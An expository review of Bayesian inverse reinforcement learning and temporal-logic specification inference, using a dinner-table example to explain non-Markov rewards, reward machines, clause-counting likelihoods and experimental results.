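# Bayesian and hierarchical methods for learning structured reward functions from human behaviour

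## What is a structured reward, and how can behaviour reveal it?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what someone is trying to achieve from a record of what they do. The inferred objective is expressed as a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to an agent's actions or the states it reaches. Stuart Russell posed the problem under this name in 1998. Control theorists had already studied essentially the same question as "inverse optimal control" since a 1964 paper by Kalman (Bajgar, Tisnikar et al., 2026, *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*).

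A structured reward is a reward function that represents the parts of a goal, such as stages, steps that must wait for other steps, or a rule that must hold from start to finish. Human goals often have such parts, but the simplest reward functions just assign each situation a number for how desirable it is.

Researchers infer rewards from behaviour because rewards are hard to write down. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of driving, where it is difficult to specify exactly how the driver should trade off different considerations. A reward is also more useful in new settings than a copy of the behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that someone who knows the reward can compute a new way of acting when the environment changes.

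### One household task as a decision process

A host laying a table for dinner follows one rule, which is to wipe the table before putting down the plate. The standard model for such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states (here, whether the plate is on the table), actions (wipe, lay the plate, wait), transition probabilities (the chance that an action leads from one state to another), and a reward for the agent to maximise. Later rewards usually count for less, because each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

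A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The host's policy might be to wipe a bare table nine times in ten. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states, and sometimes actions, from someone doing the task.

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from demonstrations and a model of the environment, and searches for reward functions that would explain the behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterised the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. This set always includes the useless reward of zero everywhere.

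### How the order gets lost

Suppose the state includes only whether the plate is on the table. On Monday the host wipes the table and then lays the plate. On Tuesday she waits a moment and then lays the plate. Both evenings produce the same sequence of states: no plate, no plate, plate. Any reward that depends on the state alone has the same total on both evenings, even though she followed the rule only on Monday.

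Rewarding the act of wiping does not solve the problem. Wiping leaves the state unchanged, so if it is the best action at the bare table, it remains the best action afterwards, and the host wipes for ever. If laying the plate is better, she never wipes. A policy that assigns one fixed action to each state therefore cannot carry out the task, whatever the reward values.

We can fix this by adding one entry to the state that records whether anyone has wiped the table while it was bare. A reward of 1 for reaching "plate down, entry true" then expresses the rule exactly. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996), in *Rewarding Behaviors*, described the same difficulty with a robot that deserves a reward for delivering coffee only if somebody asked for it earlier. They call such a reward non-Markovian because it depends on the history, not just on the present step as a Markov reward does.

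Some ordering rules need no extra memory. If the rule were "placemat before plate", and the state recorded whether each object was present, then a state with a plate but no placemat would show that the order was wrong, and penalising that state would enforce the right one. Whether a goal needs extra memory therefore depends on both the goal and how the modeller has described the state.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved a more general limit in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. For each of three types of task (a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies and a ranking of trajectories), there are environments and tasks that no Markov reward function captures. One example is the instruction "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position. The four acceptable policies are going left, right, up or down everywhere, but no reward on positions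 ranks all four above every other policy. Like their other examples, this task is not of the "A, then B" kind.

A smaller example of theirs, with two states and two actions, shows why. The task is to use each action in exactly one state, which two policies do. A reward that makes both policies optimal must make both actions optimal in each state. But then using the same action in both states is also optimal, even though it fails the task. Whether an action is right in one state depends on what the agent does in the other, and a Markov reward cannot take that into account.

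Abel and colleagues found such cases in nearly every setting they tested. They drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and some of the sets had no reward function that captured them. They also gave an algorithm that decides in polynomial time whether a suitable reward exists for a given task and environment. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (2024) later derived necessary and sufficient conditions for such a reward to exist in three classes of task.

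### Writing the history down compactly

Adding the entire past to the state would remove the limit but create a worse problem, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. The modeller needs only the small part of the history that affects the reward. Two notations for that part recur throughout the field.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for statements about time. Its raw material is propositions, true-or-false statements about the current state such as "the plate is in place". Ankit Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, set out its temporal operators: **X** ("at the next step"), **F** ("eventually"), **G** ("always") and **U** ("until"). The host's rule becomes

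(¬ plate) **U** wiped

or in words: the plate stays off the table until the table has had its wipe. The sequence "bare, wiped, wiped with plate" makes the formula true. The sequence "bare, plate, plate and wiped" makes it false at the second step, and nothing the host does afterwards can mend it. A formula used in this way is a specification: it separates acceptable executions of a task from unacceptable ones. Joined to **F** plate (a plate does eventually arrive) and **G** ¬ broken (nothing ever breaks), the ordering rule gives a small but complete specification for the evening.

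A plain LTL formula is either true or false of an execution, so a learner rewarded for satisfying it may go a long way without any signal. In *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, Adalat and Belardinelli (2025) use a version of LTL for finite sequences that returns degrees of satisfaction, and from it they build monitors that issue rewards throughout an execution. Bacchus and colleagues had earlier used a backward-looking variant of LTL, in which the reward formula is "plate now, and wiped at some time before", so that a reward never depends on the future. Their algorithm turns such formulas into an ordinary MDP by labelling each state with a summary of the relevant past.

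A reward machine does the same job with a diagram. It is a finite automaton that tracks the stage of a task and pays rewards on its transitions. In the definition of Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, it has a finite set of machine states, a starting state, possibly some terminal states, a function that picks the next machine state from the current one and the propositions that now hold, and a function that sets the reward. For the dinner table two working states suffice:

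- In u₀ ("not yet wiped"), wiping moves the machine to u₁ and pays 0. Laying the plate ends the task and pays 0.
- In u₁ ("wiped"), laying the plate ends the task and pays 1.

The reward depends on the history of the table, but it can be computed from the current pair (table state, machine state) alone, so all the standard methods for MDPs work on these pairs. An ordinary Markov reward is the special case of a machine with a single state. Because a reward machine's memory is finite, Toro Icarte and colleagues note, it cannot express a reward that depends on an unlimited count, such as how many times the agent has visited a place.

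The choice of notation affects what has to be learned. With a formula, we have to infer which rules the person follows, and with a machine we may also have to infer how much each stage is worth.

### Bayesian IRL

Behaviour rarely identifies a single reward function. Ramachandran and Amir illustrate this with a four-state process in which an action taken in one state leads by chance either back to that state or to one of two others. A high reward at any of these three states would explain why someone keeps taking that action. Their method, Bayesian IRL, therefore returns a probability distribution over reward functions rather than a single one.

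Bayesian inference starts from a prior, P(R), which expresses how plausible each reward function R is before anyone has seen the behaviour. If most states probably do not matter, the prior can favour rewards near zero. If the task has a goal, it can favour rewards that are either low or high, with little in between. The prior can also include domain knowledge. For an adventure game with keys and locked doors, Ramachandran and Amir used a prior that relates the rewards of states that differ in a single fact. They recovered the true rewards better with this prior than with priors that lacked that knowledge.

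Next comes a likelihood, the probability of the observed choices if R were the true reward. Let Q(s, a, R) be the discounted total that the person can expect if she takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. The usual assumption is that she is Boltzmann-rational: she chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(β × value). Written out,

P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q(s, a, R)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b, R)),

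where the sum runs over every action b open to her. A larger β means fewer mistakes. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she almost always takes the best action.

Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report that the model has helped to explain how people bet and where they look in advertisements. They also cite a derivation in which an agent with limited energy for deliberation chooses this way. But the model has a known weakness with irrelevant alternatives. Suppose wiping and laying the plate have equal value, so the model gives each a probability of one half. If we add a second, identical cloth to the drawer and count "wipe with the other cloth" as a separate action, each of the three actions gets a probability of one third. The total probability of wiping rises to two thirds, even though the extra cloth makes wiping no more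 valuable.

Bayes' theorem combines prior and likelihood into the posterior, the distribution that takes the behaviour D into account:

P(R | D) = P(D | R) P(R) / P(D).

#### Three evenings at the table

With only two candidate goals, the inference can be worked out by hand. Every evening the host starts at a bare, unwiped table and chooses whether to wipe it first or lay the plate first. Under "clean table", wiping first is worth 1 more than laying the plate first. Under "quick dinner", laying the plate first is worth 1 more. The observer gives each goal a prior probability of 0.5 and sets β = 1.

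She wipes first with probability e / (e + 1), about 0.731, if her goal is a clean table, and with probability 1 / (e + 1), about 0.269, if it is a quick dinner. Each evening she wipes first therefore multiplies the odds in favour of "clean table" by the ratio of these probabilities, which is e, or about 2.72.

| Evenings on which she wipes first | Odds for "clean table" | Probability |
|---|---|---|
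| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2.72 to 1 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 7.39 to 1 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 20.09 to 1 | 0.95 |

After three choices, an observer who began with no idea of the host's goal is about 95 per cent sure of it. If the host had laid the plate first on the third evening, that choice would have cancelled one of the earlier two and left the probability at 73 per cent. The observer would not have to rule out either goal, because the model allows for mistakes.

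How quickly this happens depends heavily on what the rival goal predicts. Suppose the rival is "either order will do" instead of "quick dinner", so that she would wipe first half the time under it. Each observation then multiplies the odds by only 0.731 / 0.5, or 1.46, and after three evenings the probability of "clean table" rises to about 0.76. It takes more evidence to tell a rule from indifference than from its opposite. The result also depends on β. With "quick dinner" as the rival again, raising β to 2 doubles what each choice adds to the log odds, and three evenings give a probability above 0.99.

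#### When there are too many rewards to list

A table can hold the posterior over two goals, but not over reward functions with an unknown number for every state of an environment, and in general no formula gives that posterior. Ramachandran and Amir therefore draw samples from it with a method they call PolicyWalk, which takes a random walk through the space of reward functions. At each step, it proposes a small change to the current reward function, compares the posterior probabilities of the two versions, and accepts the change with a probability that depends on their ratio. P(D) cancels in that ratio, so the method doesn't need to compute it. In the long run, the walk visits each region of the space in proportion to its posterior probability.

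Computing Q takes the most computation, since each new reward function requires solving a new planning problem. PolicyWalk saves work by keeping the current optimal policy and revising it only when a proposed change to the reward makes some other action better. The average of the samples estimates the reward, and the policy that is optimal for this average reward also has the smallest expected loss under the posterior.

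Ramachandran and Amir tested the method on random processes with 10 to 1,000 states. It estimated the true rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's algorithm and produced better policies. The result supports the inference procedure but is not evidence that people choose as the model assumes, because the demonstrators were programs. One had not quite finished learning, and the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead.

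PolicyWalk is still in use. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for instance, uses it alongside ValueWalk, a faster successor that samples Q-values first and then converts them into rewards. Most recently, Bajgar and colleagues kept the Boltzmann likelihood but replaced the random walk with a neural network that learns an approximate posterior over Q-values. On 100 small random grids, the method's 90 per cent intervals contained the true reward in 90 per cent of the states, compared with 52 per cent for an earlier network-based method. It also learned two Atari games from raw pixels and 20 demonstrations by a trained program, scoring slightly below the strongest method that returns a single answer. This is a large gain in scale, but the learned reward is still a function of the current observation and action, so a rule such as "wipe, then lay" needs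 the same repair as before.

### The hidden stage

The worked example multiplied one probability per evening, which treats the choices as independent given the goal. Ramachandran and Amir state the assumption behind this, which is that the person's policy does not change with what she has done or seen before. A host with a staged goal violates this assumption within a single evening. She wipes the bare table, then lays the plate on it. If the observer's states record only whether the plate is on the table, she takes both actions in the same state, and the observer has to treat one of them as a mistake.

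Once the state includes the stage, her policy is consistent again. But the stage is part of the host's objective, and the observer may not be able to see it. In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) study an agent that patrols four rooms in the order A, B, C, D. The agent knows which room comes next. An observer sees only the agent's location and movements, and has to infer the reward machine from how the agent's behaviour in the same place differs after different histories. Learning a structured reward can therefore require inferring both the memory and the reward values attached to it. Many methods make the problem manageable by having a person supply one of the two.

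### Three meanings of "hierarchical"

Much of the work on such problems carries the word "hierarchical", which in this literature can refer to any of three things.

The objective can be hierarchical. The dinner, for example, has stages, and one stage must come before another. Linear temporal logic (LTL) formulas and reward machines express this kind of hierarchy.

Hierarchy can describe how a person plans, even when her goal has no stages. Cundy and Filan consider someone who has to cross a city and chooses between walking and taking a taxi. Each is a familiar skill that she selects as a unit, called an "option". She may never think of borrowing a friend's bicycle, though it would be faster. An observer who assumes that she weighed every possible route may conclude that she likes sitting in taxis. Cundy and Filan treat the hierarchy as a shortcut that planners impose, and contrast this with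 earlier work by Nakahashi and colleagues (2016), which placed it in the tasks themselves.

The hierarchy can also be in the statistician's model. In a hierarchical Bayesian model, unknown quantities are drawn from distributions whose parameters are also unknown. Suppose ten hosts each care about a clean table to a different degree. If the observer treats the ten degrees as draws from one common distribution and learns that distribution too, what she learns from nine hosts gives her some information about the tenth before she observes the tenth. The layers can also be within one person's behaviour. Michini and How (2012), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide the observations into groups, each of which can be explained by a much simpler reward function than the whole would need. The observer then has to infer the grouping along with the rewards.

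## How can the rules of a task be inferred from demonstrations?

*Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Ankit Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) introduced Bayesian specification inference, which treats the rules of a task as an unknown formula in linear temporal logic (LTL). An observer records several executions of the task and uses Bayes' theorem to compute a probability for each candidate formula. This first version learned only from acceptable executions. The later supervised version by Ankit Shah and colleagues can also learn from failures if someone labels them as failures.

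### A template with three parts

LTL allows formulas of any length, so the method restricts the search to a single pattern:

φ = φ_global ∧ φ_eventual ∧ φ_order

The symbol ∧ means "and". Each part is itself a series of clauses joined by ∧, and an acceptable execution must satisfy every clause.

- φ_global has a clause **G** τ for each condition τ that must hold from start to finish, such as "no hand is touching the vase".
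- φ_eventual has a clause π_w → **F** ω_w for each required subtask w. The arrow means "if … then", and ω_w means that the subtask is complete. The condition π_w is a fact about the starting situation that makes the subtask necessary. Ankit Shah and colleagues give the example of a dessert spoon, which has to be on the table only if the menu includes dessert.
- φ_order has a clause π_v → (¬ω_w **U** ω_v) for each pair of subtasks in which v must come before w.

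For a small dinner, the whole specification might be

**G** ¬touch ∧ **F** plate ∧ **F** bowl ∧ (dessert → **F** spoon) ∧ (¬bowl **U** plate)

or in words: never touch the vase, lay a plate and a bowl, lay a spoon if there is dessert, and keep the bowl off the table until the plate is on it.

The ordering part of the formula lists every pair of steps, not just neighbouring ones. If the plate must precede the bowl and the bowl must precede the spoon, the formula also contains a clause for plate before spoon. That clause follows from the other two, so it excludes no further executions, but it changes the formula's score because one of the method's two likelihoods depends on the number of clauses.

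Before learning starts, the modeller has to supply the propositions and a labelling function, which converts the raw recording (say, the tracked positions of the crockery) into true-or-false values at each moment. The modeller also lists the conditions that might be permanent, the subtasks that might be required, and the starting condition for each subtask. The learner then chooses three subsets: the permanent conditions, the required subtasks and the ordered pairs. If the propositions don't include "wiped", the learner cannot discover the rule about wiping the table first, however many demonstrations it observes.

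The template also has no "or" between clauses. It can't express the rule of a host who accepts either a fork or chopsticks, unless the modeller defines a proposition for "fork or chopsticks in place".

### Three priors over orderings

The prior is a program that generates random formulas. It includes each candidate permanent condition and required subtask independently with probability 0.8. A random collection of "before" relations could contain a loop, so for orderings the program generates a random directed acyclic graph, in which arrows lead from each subtask to those that must follow it and never form a loop. Ankit Shah and colleagues propose three ways to generate this graph.

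The simplest prior puts every subtask into a single chain, with all possible sequences equally likely. Because it always requires a fixed order, it rules out a host who doesn't mind whether the fork or the glass comes first.

A second prior allows several chains of subtasks. The program shuffles the subtasks and adds them one by one to the current chain. After adding each subtask, it starts a new chain with probability 0.3. Subtasks within a chain have a fixed order, but a subtask in one chain can come before or after any subtask in another.

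The third prior draws a forest, a collection of branching trees. Unlike a set of chains, a forest can express a rule such as "the plate goes down before the fork and before the glass, and those two can go in either order". The program again shuffles the subtasks and inserts them one at a time. A subtask joins an existing tree with probability proportional to the tree's size, or starts a new tree with probability proportional to a constant, set to 5. If it joins a tree, it goes below the root, and the program repeats the same choice among the branches there.

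With just two subtasks, a and b, the printed settings give these prior probabilities:

| Rule | One chain | Sets of chains | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| a first | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| b first | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| Either order | 0 | 0.30 | 0.83 |

These figures seem to conflict with the claim by Ankit Shah and colleagues that the forest prior gives more probability to long chains than the prior over sets of chains does. The printed algorithm leaves two subtasks unordered five times in six. Either the code differed from the printed version, or the longer chains in their results had some other cause.

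The choice of prior matters most when there are few demonstrations, and the modeller has to choose without knowing which shape the task has. A reviewer of the original paper, in a report published by NeurIPS (2018), suggested combining the three priors into one that draws from each with probability one third. The demonstrations would then help to determine the shape of the ordering as well as its details.

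### The size principle

Suppose someone has laid the plate before the bowl on five evenings. The rules "lay a plate and a bowl" and "lay a plate and a bowl, plate first" both fit all five. A learner that only checks whether a rule fits has no basis for choosing between them, however many more evenings it sees with the plate laid first.

People can settle on one rule even when several fit the examples. In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* (2000), Tenenbaum showed eight people examples of numbers that an unknown computer program accepted and asked how likely it was to accept others. After the single example 16, they gave most numbers fairly similar ratings. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated the powers of two near 1 and everything else near 0, although "even numbers" fits those examples just as well.

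Tenenbaum explained this with the size principle. If the examples are random draws from the true concept, a concept h with |h| members gives each member a probability of 1/|h| and n examples a probability of 1/|h|ⁿ. There are 50 even numbers up to 100 but only six powers of two from 2 to 64. One example that fits both concepts therefore favours "powers of two" by a factor of 50/6, or about 8. Four such examples favour it by a factor of about 4,800, because four random even numbers would rarely all be powers of two.

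A Bayesian model with this likelihood accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in people's ratings, compared with 74 per cent for a version that checked only whether each concept fitted the examples. The experiment was small, but Tenenbaum reports a similar advantage in a task where people learned new words from photographs of objects.

### Two ways to score a formula

To apply the size principle to a task, the observer needs to know how many executions satisfy each formula. That number depends on the environment and the demonstrator. Ankit Shah and colleagues assume the observer knows neither, so they use the number of clauses as a proxy. A formula with N clauses has 2^N possible patterns of true and false clauses, and only one makes the whole formula true. If all patterns are equally likely, each extra clause halves the share of executions that satisfy the formula.

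Let φ₁ have N₁ clauses and φ₂ have N₂, and let α be an acceptable demonstration that satisfies φ₁. The clause-counting likelihood is defined through the ratio

P(α | φ₁) / P(α | φ₂) = 2^N₁ / 2^N₂ if α also satisfies φ₂, and 2^N₁ / ε if α breaks φ₂.

The learner multiplies a formula's prior probability by 2^N for every demonstration that satisfies the formula and by a constant ε for every one that doesn't. Because ε is not zero, a single mistaken demonstration does not eliminate a formula.

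The alternative likelihood ignores the number of clauses and gives a demonstration a probability of 1 − ε if it satisfies the formula and ε otherwise. This likelihood corresponds to the weaker model in Tenenbaum's comparison.

The rule "do a and b" is written **F** a ∧ **F** b, which has two clauses. The rule "do a and b, a first" adds ¬b **U** a, which makes three. Under clause counting, each demonstration that satisfies both rules multiplies the odds for the stricter one by 2³/2² = 2, so five multiply them by 2⁵ = 32. The other likelihood gives each demonstration the same probability under both rules, so the odds don't change.

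The final answer also depends on the prior. If a and b are certainly both required and a comes first in all five demonstrations, the probability of "a first" ends up as follows:

| Prior over orderings | Counting clauses | Not counting clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Sets of chains | 0.97 | 0.54 |
| Forest | 0.76 | 0.09 |

Without clause counting, the first demonstration rules out "b first" and later ones have no effect, so the figures in the right-hand column would be the same after one demonstration or a hundred. Clause counting lets the evidence accumulate. The factor of 32 is also exactly right here, because a host who chose the order by tossing a coin would put "a" first five times in a row with probability 1/32.

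### When clauses are not coin tosses

The factor is too large for longer orderings. The following calculations are not in the papers. A fixed order of four subtasks adds six pairwise clauses, so clause counting multiplies the odds for it by 2⁶ = 64 per demonstration. But four subtasks can be done in only 24 orders, so if someone with no ordering rule picks one at random, the right factor is 24.

| Ordering rule | Clauses | Factor from counting clauses | Factor from counting orders |
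|---|---|---|---|
| a before b, and c before d | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| a before each of b, c and d | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| Fixed order of four | 6 | 64 | 24 |
| Fixed order of eight | 28 | about 268 million | 40,320 |

Clause counting is accurate in the top row because the two clauses concern different subtasks and are independent. The clauses in the other rows overlap. If a comes before b and b comes before c, then a must come before c, so that third clause should not be counted. The eventual and ordering clauses also overlap, since **F** a and ¬b **U** a both require a to happen at some point.

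The error compounds with each demonstration. After five demonstrations of the same four-step order, counting clauses multiplies the odds by about 1.1 billion, while counting orders multiplies them by about 8 million, a difference of a factor of 135. The error matters more when the learner has seen only one or two demonstrations, because after five the odds are very large under either method.

Suppose the learner knows that all four subtasks are required and uses the prior over sets of chains. Before it sees any executions, the probability that the task has one complete fixed order is 0.7³, or 34 per cent. Seeing a single execution should show the learner which order to consider but not whether any order is compulsory, because every execution has some order. The probability should therefore stay at 34 per cent.

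| Probability that the full order is compulsory | Before | After one demonstration | After a second in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting clauses | 34% | 55% | 93% |
| Counting orders | 34% | 34% | 75% |
| Not counting | 34% | 6% | 6% |

Clause counting raises the probability to 55 per cent without real evidence. The likelihood that ignores clauses errs in the opposite direction. The demonstration rules out 23 of the 24 possible fixed orders, but this likelihood gives no extra weight to the remaining order for having predicted what happened.

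The same problem appears if the weights are read as probabilities. A NeurIPS reviewer noted that the original paper gives only an odds ratio and does not show explicitly how it serves as a likelihood. In a likelihood, the probabilities of all possible executions under a given formula must add up to 1. But with 24 equally likely orders as the baseline, a formula that fixes the order of four steps would give its one permitted execution a probability of 64/24, or about 2.7.

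Ankit Shah and colleagues present clause counting as a proxy for the true likelihood. They also regard superfluous ordering rules as fairly harmless, because a robot that obeys them still behaves acceptably. This is reasonable as long as the robot only carries out the task and can satisfy the extra rules. But if the same formula is used to judge other people's executions, some good ones will be rejected for breaking a superfluous rule.

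A better score would account for how often random behaviour in the environment satisfies each formula. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2018) infers rules that a whole history either satisfies or violates, using demonstrations from an agent in an uncertain environment. As Ankit Shah and colleagues describe it, the likelihood depends on how often the demonstrations satisfy a rule compared with how often random behaviour would. Clause counting is the special case in which the demonstrator almost never fails and random behaviour satisfies each clause independently with probability one half. The general version would give a fixed order of four the correct factor of 24 if random behaviour in that environment produced all the orders equally often.

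### Learning from failures

In the supervised version, each execution has the label "acceptable" or "unacceptable". A good formula should be true of the acceptable executions and false of the others.

The clause-counting argument carries over with one change. Of the 2^N patterns of true and false clauses, only one satisfies the formula, which leaves 2^N − 1 ways to fail, as Ankit Shah, Wadhwania and Julie Shah (2020), in *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks*, state. If two formulas both correctly reject an unacceptable execution, the ratio of their likelihoods is

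2^N₁ (2^N₂ − 1) / (2^N₂ (2^N₁ − 1)).

For three clauses against two, this ratio is 24/28, or about 0.86. The stricter formula does slightly worse because it rejects more executions and so assigns each particular failure a lower probability. The difference quickly becomes negligible as the number of clauses grows, and with eight clauses against seven the ratio is 0.996. For failures, the clause-counting likelihood therefore behaves almost like the one that ignores clauses.

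Failures are most useful when the rival formulas classify them differently. If the host does b and then a, and somebody labels the evening unacceptable, "a first" classifies it correctly and "either order" does not. The odds then shift toward "a first" by a factor that depends on ε and can be far larger than the factor of 2 from a successful evening.

Ankit Shah and colleagues chose ε so that one demonstration that breaks a formula would cancel the support of four that satisfy it. They give its value as 4 × log 2 × M, where M is the largest number of clauses that any formula in the task could have. This is always greater than 1, so it cannot be a probability, and 1 − ε would be negative. It does make sense as a penalty on a logarithmic scale, where a violation would have a weight of 2^(−4M), exactly enough to cancel four demonstrations that each contribute 2^M.

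On that reading, the penalty is severe for close rivals. With two subtasks and no permanent conditions, M is 3 (two eventual clauses and one ordering clause). One acceptable evening in which b comes first gives "a first" a weight of 2⁻¹² and "either order" a weight of 2². It would take 14 evenings in which a comes first to make the weights equal. The actual program may have used a milder penalty, because in the paper's dinner-table experiment the most probable formula included an order that four of the 71 demonstrations broke. Under the logarithmic reading, those four would have outweighed the other 67 many times over.

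### Sampling the formulas

The number of candidate formulas grows too quickly for the learner to score them all. With one possible permanent condition, eight possible subtasks and the prior over sets of chains, there are about 200 million combinations of the three subsets. Ankit Shah and colleagues therefore use Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), the family of random-walk methods that includes PolicyWalk. They wrote the model in webppl, a programming language for probabilistic models, and drew 10,000 samples after discarding the first 100. They estimate a formula's posterior probability as the share of samples in which it appears.

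The 2023 journal version illustrates a single step of the walk. A demonstrator has completed subtask a before b in one recording and b before a in another, and both are acceptable. The walk is at "do a and b", and the program proposes "do a and b, a first". The second recording violates the proposed formula, so that formula has a much lower posterior probability than the current one, and the walk will probably stay where it is. With the logarithmic reading of ε, the likelihood of the proposed formula is about 8,000 times lower.

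The acceptance rule printed in this illustration contains a small error. It compares full posterior probabilities, but the proposals are already drawn from the prior, so a formula that the prior favours would benefit twice. With such proposals, the rule should compare only the likelihoods. The error probably did not affect the reported results, because webppl does the sampling with its own routine.

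Each step takes much less computation than in PolicyWalk, because the program only has to check whether a formula holds in each recording and doesn't have to solve a planning problem.

### Judging executions and predicting choices

Bayesian specification inference does not model how people choose, so it needs only the sequence of states, whereas Bayesian IRL also needs the actions, a model of the environment and a value for β. It produces a probability distribution over classifiers that label executions acceptable or unacceptable. Ankit Shah and colleagues compare this to watching a friend play a video game, where a viewer can often tell whether the friend has completed a mission long before the viewer could complete it.

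This separation is useful when the environment is hard to model, or when the robot moves quite differently from the person who demonstrated the task. But it also means the method doesn't account for convenience. Suppose the plates are in a cupboard beside the table and the glasses are in another room. A host with no ordering rule might still lay the plates first on 90% of evenings to save time, while a host with the rule might do so on 95%. Five evenings with the plates first should then multiply the odds for the rule by (0.95/0.9)⁵, or about 1.3, but clause counting multiplies them by 32.

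An IRL method with a model of the kitchen could in principle make this correction, because it would predict the convenient order from the layout, but it would also need a reward that can depend on the history. Bayesian specification inference can already express the rule but cannot tell it apart from a habit. The size principle assumes that demonstrations are random draws from everything the demonstrator would accept, and people who repeat a familiar task rarely vary it at random.

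The two models also treat mistakes differently. A Boltzmann-rational host is more likely to make a mistake that loses little reward than one that loses a lot. In specification inference, every execution that breaks a formula receives the same penalty, whether the host put one spoon down early or left out half the crockery. The formula also does not record how much each rule matters. If a guest arrives early and the host doesn't have time to both wipe the table and lay the bowls, the posterior can give the probability that each rule exists, but not which one the host would rather break.

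### Other formulas and unreliable recordings

Later work has relaxed some of these assumptions, mostly outside the Bayesian framework. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, do without the fixed template. Their program enumerates all formulas up to a certain size in a version of LTL for finite sequences and keeps those consistent with every label so far. It then looks for an execution that one remaining formula accepts and another rejects, and asks a teacher whether that execution is acceptable.

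One of their examples is a delivery robot that must follow every pickup with a delivery before it picks up anything else:

**G**(pickup → **X**(¬pickup **U** deliver))

Ankit Shah and colleagues' template has no clause for a rule that applies again after each pickup. At one point in the example, the program is choosing between this rule and a weaker one that only requires a delivery at some time after each pickup. It asks the teacher about the sequence "pickup, pickup, deliver", and the teacher rejects it, which eliminates the weaker rule.

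The program can find out whether an order is compulsory by asking the teacher about an execution in the other order. It therefore doesn't have to treat repetition as evidence, as Ankit Shah and colleagues do with the size principle. The teacher has to be available, though, and has to answer correctly. A single wrong label can permanently eliminate the true formula, whereas a Bayesian learner would only lower its probability. Roy and Huang tested the method with a simulated teacher.

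Recordings can also contain errors. If a sensor briefly registers the bowl in place before the plate, an acceptable execution will appear to break the rule. Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, address this by allowing up to k of the true-or-false values in each recording to be wrong. For a recording with two moments and two propositions, k = 1 gives five possible versions of what happened: the recording itself and four with one value reversed. Their program searches for the smallest formula that is true of at least one version of each acceptable recording and false of at least one version of each unacceptable one, apart from a permitted share of exceptions.

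Preferring small formulas is the opposite of what clause counting does. The preference for small formulas works because Fahim and colleagues also have unacceptable recordings, which force the formula to exclude something. With acceptable recordings alone, the smallest formula that fits may be one that almost any execution would satisfy. The 2018 method had to learn only from acceptable recordings, so it needed a reason to prefer the stricter rule.

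## How accurate are the inferred rules, and how can a robot act on them?

Ankit Shah and colleagues tested Bayesian specification inference on a simulated navigation task, a real dinner table and simulated air-combat exercises. In the first two, they knew the true formula and could measure how much of it the method recovered. They scored each inferred formula by dividing the number of clauses it shares with the true formula by the number that appear in either. A formula with all 12 true clauses and one extra clause scores 12/13, or 0.92. Because the method returns a distribution over formulas, they report the average score over the distribution and the best score among the five most probable formulas.

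### Finding the order of a route

In the navigation task, a programmed agent has to visit several points while keeping clear of five threats. The threats take new random positions in every demonstration, and the agent may skip any point that lies too close to one. The three scenarios differ in the order they require:

| Required order | Prior over sets of chains | Forest prior |
|---|---|---|
| Four points in one fixed order | Exact rules, given enough demonstrations | Closer with few demonstrations, but still incomplete after 30 |
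| Points 1, 3 and 5 in order, 2 and 4 at any time | True formula among the top five from 10 demonstrations | The same |
| Five points in any order | True formula ranked first from 10 demonstrations | The same, with more superfluous orders lower down |

In the fixed-order scenario, Ankit Shah and colleagues also compared the two likelihoods, using the prior that always assumes a single chain. The likelihood that counts clauses recovered more of the formula, and its distribution narrowed to fewer formulas as demonstrations were added. The likelihood that does not count clauses kept giving more weight to simple formulas that every demonstration satisfied, and its distribution did not narrow in this way.

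Inference took 10 minutes on average with five demonstrations and 90 minutes with 50. For comparison, Ankit Shah and colleagues ran TempLogIn, an earlier program that builds formulas clause by clause in a related logic for numerical signals. It took 33 minutes to find formulas with three clauses, and these captured none of the rules. With five or ten clauses, it had not finished after 24 hours. However, TempLogIn has to work out the propositions from the raw signals, whereas the team supplied them to its own program.

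### Seventy-one dinner tables

For the dinner-table test, six people set a table 71 times in total, using up to eight pieces: a dinner plate, an appetiser plate, a bowl, a mug, a water glass, a knife, a fork and a spoon. The menu determined which pieces they needed. A motion-capture system tracked the pieces and the demonstrators' wrists.

The true specification had three parts. The wrists must never come too close to a centrepiece, every piece the menu calls for must end up on the table, and the dinner plate, appetiser plate and bowl must be placed in that order because they form a stack.

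With the prior over sets of chains, the true formula was among the five most probable for every number of demonstrations tested. This is a generous test, because a robot that follows one formula will follow the most probable one. In a later robot experiment on the same data, the true formula ranked fourth after 30 demonstrations.

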